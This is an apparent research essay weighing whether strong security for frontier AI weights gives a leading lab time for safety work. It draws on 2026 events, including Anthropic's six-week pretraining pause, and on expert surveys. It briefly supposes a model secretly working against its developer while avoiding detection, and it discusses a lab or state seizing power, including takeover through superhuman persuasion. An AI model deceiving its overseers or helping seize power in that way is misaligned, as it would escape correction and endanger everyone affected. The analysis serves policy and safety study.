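These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, that companies will scale as fast as they can whatever happens. OpenAI stopped work on its best models even though it had close competitors and no protection against theft by states, so it evidently didn't need a secure lead to stop. But a company has strong reasons to stop after its own agents have attacked someone, including lawsuits, government investigations and the risk of a repeat. Stopping then doesn't show that it would stop just because an employee was worried.

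The difference matters because the failures that people fear most might not cause a visible incident. A model secretly working against its developer would try to avoid one. If it succeeded, a leader that pauses only after an incident would carry on until it was too late.

Pausing was also easier in August because several companies were under pressure at once. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when everyone slows down and nobody may overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind.

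The restricted release of Mythos is better evidence of a developer spending its lead, because Anthropic acted on what the model could do. It gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's own estimate, written in October, that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Withholding a model reduces a developer's sales but doesn't necessarily slow its research, because its staff can still use the model to build the next one.

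### Six weeks with no incident

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for "an extra year or two". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety. How a secure lead is used may therefore depend on which company has it.

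Two months later, Anthropic gave the optimists their best evidence so far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than six to 12 months.

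On those figures, Anthropic gave up between about a ninth and a quarter of the American lead over China. The true loss is probably lower, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to work on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. These transfers could slow its progress for longer than the pause. Amodei said he would extend the pause if security was not good enough by January.

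With this delay, Anthropic used part of its lead to protect its weights. Supporters of security usually argue that such protection gives a leader time to work on safety, but a company that starts late may lose some of that time to the security work itself.

*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. It had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble.

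The delay is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will give up weeks without an accident forcing it to, but much weaker evidence that it would give up longer periods. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei asked for, and he still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would probably take an international agreement.

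Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it can use the model for safety and security research but will not use it to make future models more capable. This limits use inside the company, which the restricted release of Mythos did not. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

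Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait longer, about 60 to 90 days at first. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, he would also stop developers from training or deploying models above a set capability until they had suitable safeguards. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. They did not explain who would enforce it. Companies may not be free to agree to slow down together, because competition law could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal.

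Companies may not always have a financial incentive to race. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor cited by UA.News, argues that slowing down could suit the labs because each new model costs more to train. If so, a joint slowdown is easier to imagine than a leader stopping alone, because companies that slowed down together wouldn't lose customers to each other.

### When the leader is a government

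A government could end up controlling the lead by taking over a lab or deciding what the lab may release. In June 2026, the American government showed that it could stop a leading model quickly. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply with a Department of Commerce directive, and restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions.

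The Atlantic Council describes the directive as a brief attempt to keep adversaries away from frontier models. The directive gave nobody extra time for alignment research. It shows that the government will accept a commercial cost when it sees a threat from abroad, but a government with that motive might just as easily tell a lab to go faster.

President Trump has rejected a general slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that he promised never to hold AI back. Days earlier he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

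Under the present administration, a secure lead would probably be used to stay ahead of China. A serious accident or a different president could change that. Greenblatt's Plan B relies on the American government, which would need to show far more political will than it has so far.

### A lead that outsiders cannot see

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the government will take control of advanced AI one security problem at a time. Officials will ask whether criminals can get round a model's safeguards, whether Chinese companies can distill it, and whether someone can steal it from a poorly protected data centre. These are fair questions, and a company can usually answer only that such an attack is unlikely or would take time. Whenever that answer doesn't satisfy officials, they have a reason to add another restriction.

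Leicht thinks control could last because AI would help to maintain it. A government with the best models could use them to watch competing projects, track advanced chips and move further ahead. States could not stop the printing press in this way, but AI depends on large data centres and a few suppliers that a government can control.

Leicht already sees the early stages. Companies have begun asking the administration before they release models, although no law requires it. The administration stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more partners and told OpenAI to wait before releasing its GPT-5.6 models. An executive order has also made the NSA, an intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models raise national security concerns. In October, after Leicht wrote, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which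 fits Leicht's prediction well.

The June directive fits less well, because the government withdrew it within weeks. Leicht expects such reversals but thinks some control usually remains afterwards. The lasting lockdown he forecasts has mostly not happened so far.

Companies could seize power too. Greenblatt and his co-author say the leader might prevent others from building misaligned superintelligence by sharing an alignment method that takes few resources, staying ahead of everyone, persuading governments to regulate, or sabotaging its competitors. The last option includes taking over the world with superhuman persuasion or a private army. A leader could therefore spend its whole lead on safety and still end up ruling everyone else.

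This danger lowers the value of a secure lead. In the earlier example, an extra year lowered the risk of losing control by 25 percentage points if the leader used it for safety. Suppose a secret lead also adds five points to the chance that somebody seizes power, and that a seizure of power would be as bad as losing control. Security then reduces the total risk only if the chance that the leader uses the year for safety is above one in five. If the secret lead adds 15 points instead, that chance has to be above three in five. This calculation leaves out the benefit of keeping the model from terrorists, which doesn't depend on how the leader behaves.

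### Letting outsiders in

Strict security can reduce the number of people able to notice a leader's misconduct. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show all staff with regular clearance its complete Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly edited version. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

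Security can also restrain the people in charge. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer limit what its staff, including the chief executive, can do with a model. Requiring several people to approve any change to a model makes it harder for a spy to tamper with the model and for an executive to give it secret loyalties. A lab's security is therefore more likely to concentrate power if its leaders can switch it off.

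Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers, who see the whole Risk Report except for legally necessary cuts and can publish their criticisms if they reveal no secrets. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. But the company writes the report and may leave out what reviewers most need to know.

Evaluators who work inside the company could learn more. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside the bank's staff. The evaluators would need to see training plans, safety tests and how much computing power each project gets. Each would be one more insider a foreign intelligence service could recruit, but almost none of their work requires permission to copy the weights. A lab could let them query the model through the same narrow interface its own researchers use.

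Leicht wants to spread this knowledge beyond the companies and the intelligence agencies. He suggests stronger protection for whistleblowers, a role for civilian agencies, and an investigator who can demand evidence after an incident, as American accident investigators do after a plane crash. He also wants Congress to pass a law soon, even if it is imperfect, because lawmakers who act in a panic tend to give the president more power. He values independent evaluators because officials will find it harder to move oversight into a secret agency if better experts already work outside it.

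These measures would also help with the sceptics' worry, since a company finds it harder to fake a pause when outsiders can see its schedule. But the measures would not make an unwilling leader slow down.

### A promise the leader could not take back

A commitment would be good evidence if it required the leader to give something up, applied before an accident, and let someone else decide when to restart. None of the promises described here meets all three conditions. Anthropic's November delay came closest, but the company itself decided when to start and end it.

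A lab could agree, for example, to pause for half of its lead once a model can automate most of the lab's research. Outside evaluators would judge when the model reached that point and how far behind the nearest competitor was. If the lead were eight months, the lab would spend four months using its computing power for safety research instead of making its models more capable. If a theft cut the lead to two months, the pause would shrink to one month. People who disagree about security could then see how much safety work a theft would prevent.

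The lab would also need to give up its power to cancel the agreement. It could sign a contract requiring it to pay a very large sum if it restarted early, or accept a licence that a regulator could withdraw. A law would be stronger because it could bind every American developer, leaving the leader to worry only about foreign competitors. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would meet this condition if Congress passed it with penalties and gave inspectors access to the labs.

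Even without such a law, a lab could make its promises easier to check. Before each large training run, it could give outside evaluators the planned start date, the safety and security conditions for starting, and the share of computing power set aside for safety. The evaluators could later publish whether the lab kept to the plan. If a leader with a comfortable lead and no recent accident repeatedly delayed training runs until it met its own conditions, sceptics would have good reason to change their minds.

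## How the five beliefs combine into a ranking

A leader's promise to spend its lead on safety achieves little if a rival can steal the model anyway, and strong defences protect very little safety work if the leader never slows down. Each belief therefore changes how much the others matter. A simple formula shows this. It is a made-up illustration, not a published estimate:

months of safety work gained = cut in the chance of theft × months of lead that theft would erase × share of those months the leader spends on safety

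Timelines and the skill of state attackers determine the first factor, because defences help only if they are ready in time and work against the likely thief. The lead over open models determines the second, and the leader's conduct determines the third. How much good each extra month does depends on one's view of alignment.

Suppose Clara and Hugo are considering the same security programme. Clara thinks it would cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, that a theft would erase 12 months of lead, and that the leader would spend half of those months on safety. Hugo's figures are 10 points, four months and a tenth. The table also shows what happens if Clara adopts just one of Hugo's beliefs.

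| Case | Cut in chance of theft | Months of lead erased | Share spent on safety | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.3 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Clara, with Hugo's view of the defences | 0.1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clara, with Hugo's view of the lead | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clara, with Hugo's view of the leader | 0.3 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Hugo | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Clara's result is 45 times Hugo's, although they differ by only three to five times on each factor. No single belief explains the gap. The most important of the three beliefs here is whether leaders are careless, but even if Hugo convinced Clara that they are, her result would still be nine times his.

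### What a month is worth

In the earlier example about alignment, 12 extra months lowered the risk of losing control of AI by 25 percentage points if alignment needs months of work, by two points if it needs many years, and by one point if it needs little work. If each month helps equally, Clara's 1.8 months would lower the risk by 3.75, 0.3 or 0.15 points. How much work someone thinks alignment needs can therefore change the result 25-fold, more than any other factor.

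In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a very different model and gets a value close to the highest of these. In this model, three equal labs race from AI that automates the engineering behind machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

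In this model, if all three labs took one month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about two percentage points. If only one lab did, it would fall by about 0.7 points, because the other two would not slow down. The lower figure may be more relevant to a secure lead, which gives extra time to one developer. Gan also assumes that researchers keep learning about safety during the delay. Without that learning, slowing down raises the risk in his model, because people live with dangerous systems for longer.

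### When extra racing cancels the gain

Better security might cause extra racing, and the formula can subtract the months of safety work lost to it. Clara's result stays positive despite a good deal of extra racing, turning negative only if the loss exceeds 1.8 months. Hugo's turns negative if the loss exceeds 0.04 months, a little over a day, so he has to be almost certain that security does not encourage racing.

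Gan's model gives a rough idea of how large the loss could be. In it, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by 2.5. If each month of head start counted for twice as much, the race would take 14.6 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 per cent. If better security had that effect, and each month cut from the race were a month of safety work, the loss would be 3.4 months, almost twice Clara's gain.

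But theft can also add a competitor. A fourth lab shortens Gan's race to the same 14.6 months, so a thief who becomes a full competitor shortens it as much as security that doubles the value of a head start. The results match because both changes push the labs to the highest research spending the model allows. Gan does not model theft or foreign rivals, so he cannot show which effect would be larger in practice.

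He also finds that if each lab published its discoveries immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, taking 69 months. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Theft is a poor substitute for publication because it goes one way and usually comes late, so this finding is weaker support than it seems for the sceptics who want rivals to have access to each other's models.

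How much security adds to racing may also depend on how dangerous developers think the technology is. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms always race if the risk of disaster is low enough and always hold back if it is high enough. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Security is most likely to add racing in that middle range, since firms are already racing when the risk is low.

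It also matters whom the defences keep out. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan thinks that states could almost certainly steal models from the three biggest labs and that organised criminals or rival companies might be able to. Keeping out rival companies mainly makes winning more valuable to a company, while keeping out foreign states mainly makes it more valuable to a government. The downsides of reaching SL3 may therefore be quite different from those of going on to SL5.

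### Adding the harm that thieves do

The formula so far counts only the time that theft takes away from safety work. A thief can also use the model to kill people, however well or badly the leader behaves. This needs a separate term:

harm from misuse prevented = cut in the chance that a violent group gets the model × extra risk of catastrophe if it does

Suppose Hugo thinks the programme would cut the first chance by 10 percentage points, and that such a theft would raise the risk of catastrophe by three points. This term then lowers the risk by 0.3 points. His 0.04 months of safety work lower it by only about 0.08 points, even if alignment needs just months of work. So most of his case for security is about misuse. With both terms included, extra racing would have to take away nearly six days of safety work before security did more harm than good.

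Like the first formula, this term shrinks as the lead over open models gets shorter.

### Why a small gain can still rank high

To rank security, Hugo has to compare it with other uses of the money. Suppose the chance of theft is now 50 per cent and a theft would leave no time for safety work. Clara then expects three months of safety work on average, and the programme raises this to 4.8 months. Hugo expects 0.2 months, and the programme raises this to 0.24.

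Suppose the same money could instead pay for research that makes every month of the leader's safety work 10 per cent more productive. That would be worth 0.3 months to Clara and 0.02 to Hugo. Security is six times as good as the research for Clara and twice as good for Hugo, even though he gains 45 times less from security than she does. A short lead and a careless leader reduce the value of both options by the same proportion, so they do not affect this comparison.

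They matter a great deal when the alternative does not depend on the leader's spare time. A law could force a careless leader to slow down, and better defences against disease would help no matter who had the model. Hugo should therefore rank regulation well above security, but he has no strong reason to rank research meant for the leader's pause above security too.

### What the formula leaves out

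Strict security slows safety research. If Clara's programme slowed it by a third, her 4.8 months would yield only 3.2 months' worth of research, and her gain would shrink from 1.8 months to 0.2. Hugo's gain would become a small loss. The formula also leaves out sabotage and the danger that a leader with a secret lead seizes power.

*Against racing to AGI* notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could also substantially reduce a developer's lead. A programme that protects only weights would then save fewer months than the formula implies.

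The beliefs may also be correlated. Suppose someone thinks Clara and Hugo are equally likely to be right about each factor. If the factors are independent, the expected gain is 0.2 × 8 × 0.3, or 0.48 months. If one of the two is right about everything, the expected gain is the average of their estimates, 1.8 and 0.04, or 0.92 months. Multiplying the average guesses could therefore underrate security by almost half.

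Such links are plausible. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a project with a large lead can pause before its models become hard to control and still have time for safety work later. A longer lead may therefore also mean a more careful leader. Short timelines lower the first factor but may raise the second, because stealing a model that can automate AI research helps a thief catch up faster.

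### Seven consistent worldviews

People tend to hold these beliefs in combinations, and each combination suggests a rank for security. The ranks and levels below are inferences from the beliefs, and someone who holds those beliefs might still choose differently.

| Worldview | Rank of security | Level it would fund |
|---|---|---|
| One country must keep superintelligence from its rivals, and a government-backed effort can do it | First | SL5, for methods as well as weights |
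| Alignment needs months, and a careful company would spend its lead on it | First or second, level with alignment research | SL4 for unreleased models, with the option of SL5 |
| Alignment is cheap, and terrorists with a stolen model are the main danger | Near the top until labs reach SL3, then low | SL3 |
| Alignment needs many years, so only an agreed halt helps | Second, behind the agreement | SL4 or SL5 at declared data centres, with access for inspectors |
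| Open models are close behind, and leaders will not slow down | Low, behind regulation | SL3 |
| No lab that serves the public can keep out a leading state | Low, behind preparing for theft | SL3 |
| A prize that nobody can steal makes states race harder | Low, and harmful above SL3 | SL3 |

All seven would pay for at least SL3, mostly because it stops criminals. They disagree about the much more expensive steps beyond it.

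The second worldview resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company spends its whole lead of two to nine months on safety. If security cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, as in Clara's case, the company would gain 0.6 to 2.7 months for safety work. The top of that range is higher than Clara's result, even though the lead is shorter, because the company spends all of its lead on safety.

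Supporters of a halt also have a reason to rank security at least second. 80,000 Hours reports that *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, the world may have to rely on whatever lead a careful developer has protected. If it does, inspectors and security engineers would know where to work, because about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

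Someone who cannot choose between these worldviews could spread their effort. Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. He thought people worried about existential risk were giving little attention to standards and security. This is a reason to put additional effort into those two areas, but it gets weaker as more people take up the work.

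### How experts rank security

Two groups have asked experts to set priorities, though neither asked about the five beliefs. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who described their jobs, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

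The respondents rated the importance and tractability of the areas they knew on scales from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

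| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what larger models will be able to do | 5.00 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Confidential computing (protecting a model while it runs) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Debate (models criticise each other's reasoning for a human judge) | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 |
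| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 34 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |

Weight security ranks 31st overall but ties for 11th on importance alone. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million, although they give the number as eight in their summary. Six of the nine are about security, including access control, which has the widest gap between the two scores.

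The low tractability scores are weak evidence against a large security programme because the $10 million in the question is less than a thousandth of the cost of a full-scale SL5 data centre. O'Brien and colleagues themselves suggest that governments make larger investments in these areas over two to five years.

The survey's respondents scored weight security above all five methods in the category for scalable oversight and alignment, including debate. They mostly preferred testing and monitoring to both. They did not rate regulation or a slowdown, because the survey covered only technical work.

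Only four people rated weight security. If one of them had given it one more point for tractability, it would have moved from 31st to 22nd. Seven people rated data centre security, but they disagreed more than the raters of almost any other area. This may be because some of them thought states could break into any data centre, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

The agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 compares security projects only with each other, so it cannot show whether security should come before alignment research. Fourteen workshop participants, half of them from industry, rated the importance of each project. Seven other experts estimated the effort. The team then calculated:

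cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

On this measure, a shared hub of guidance scores 2.29 and a tamper-resistant module for weights scores 0.03, although the module's importance score is about four times as high. The formula gives higher scores to quick, neglected projects. It also scores each project separately, which suits a hub but not SL5, where one missing layer may let an attacker in.

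The order of the most important projects is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. The team converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The tenth-ranked project would have come first if two participants had rated it 5 instead of 4.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI labs. Audit protocols and specifications for testing labs with simulated attacks scored highest for cost-effectiveness after the hub, and both could bring Irregular business. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. Outside experts gave the ratings, but Irregular's staff helped design the method.

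In both studies, experts rated hardware that protects a running model as very important but difficult to build. A donor with $10 million could reasonably conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere. A government deciding whether to pay for SL5 would need to know what billions of dollars could achieve, and neither study covered that.
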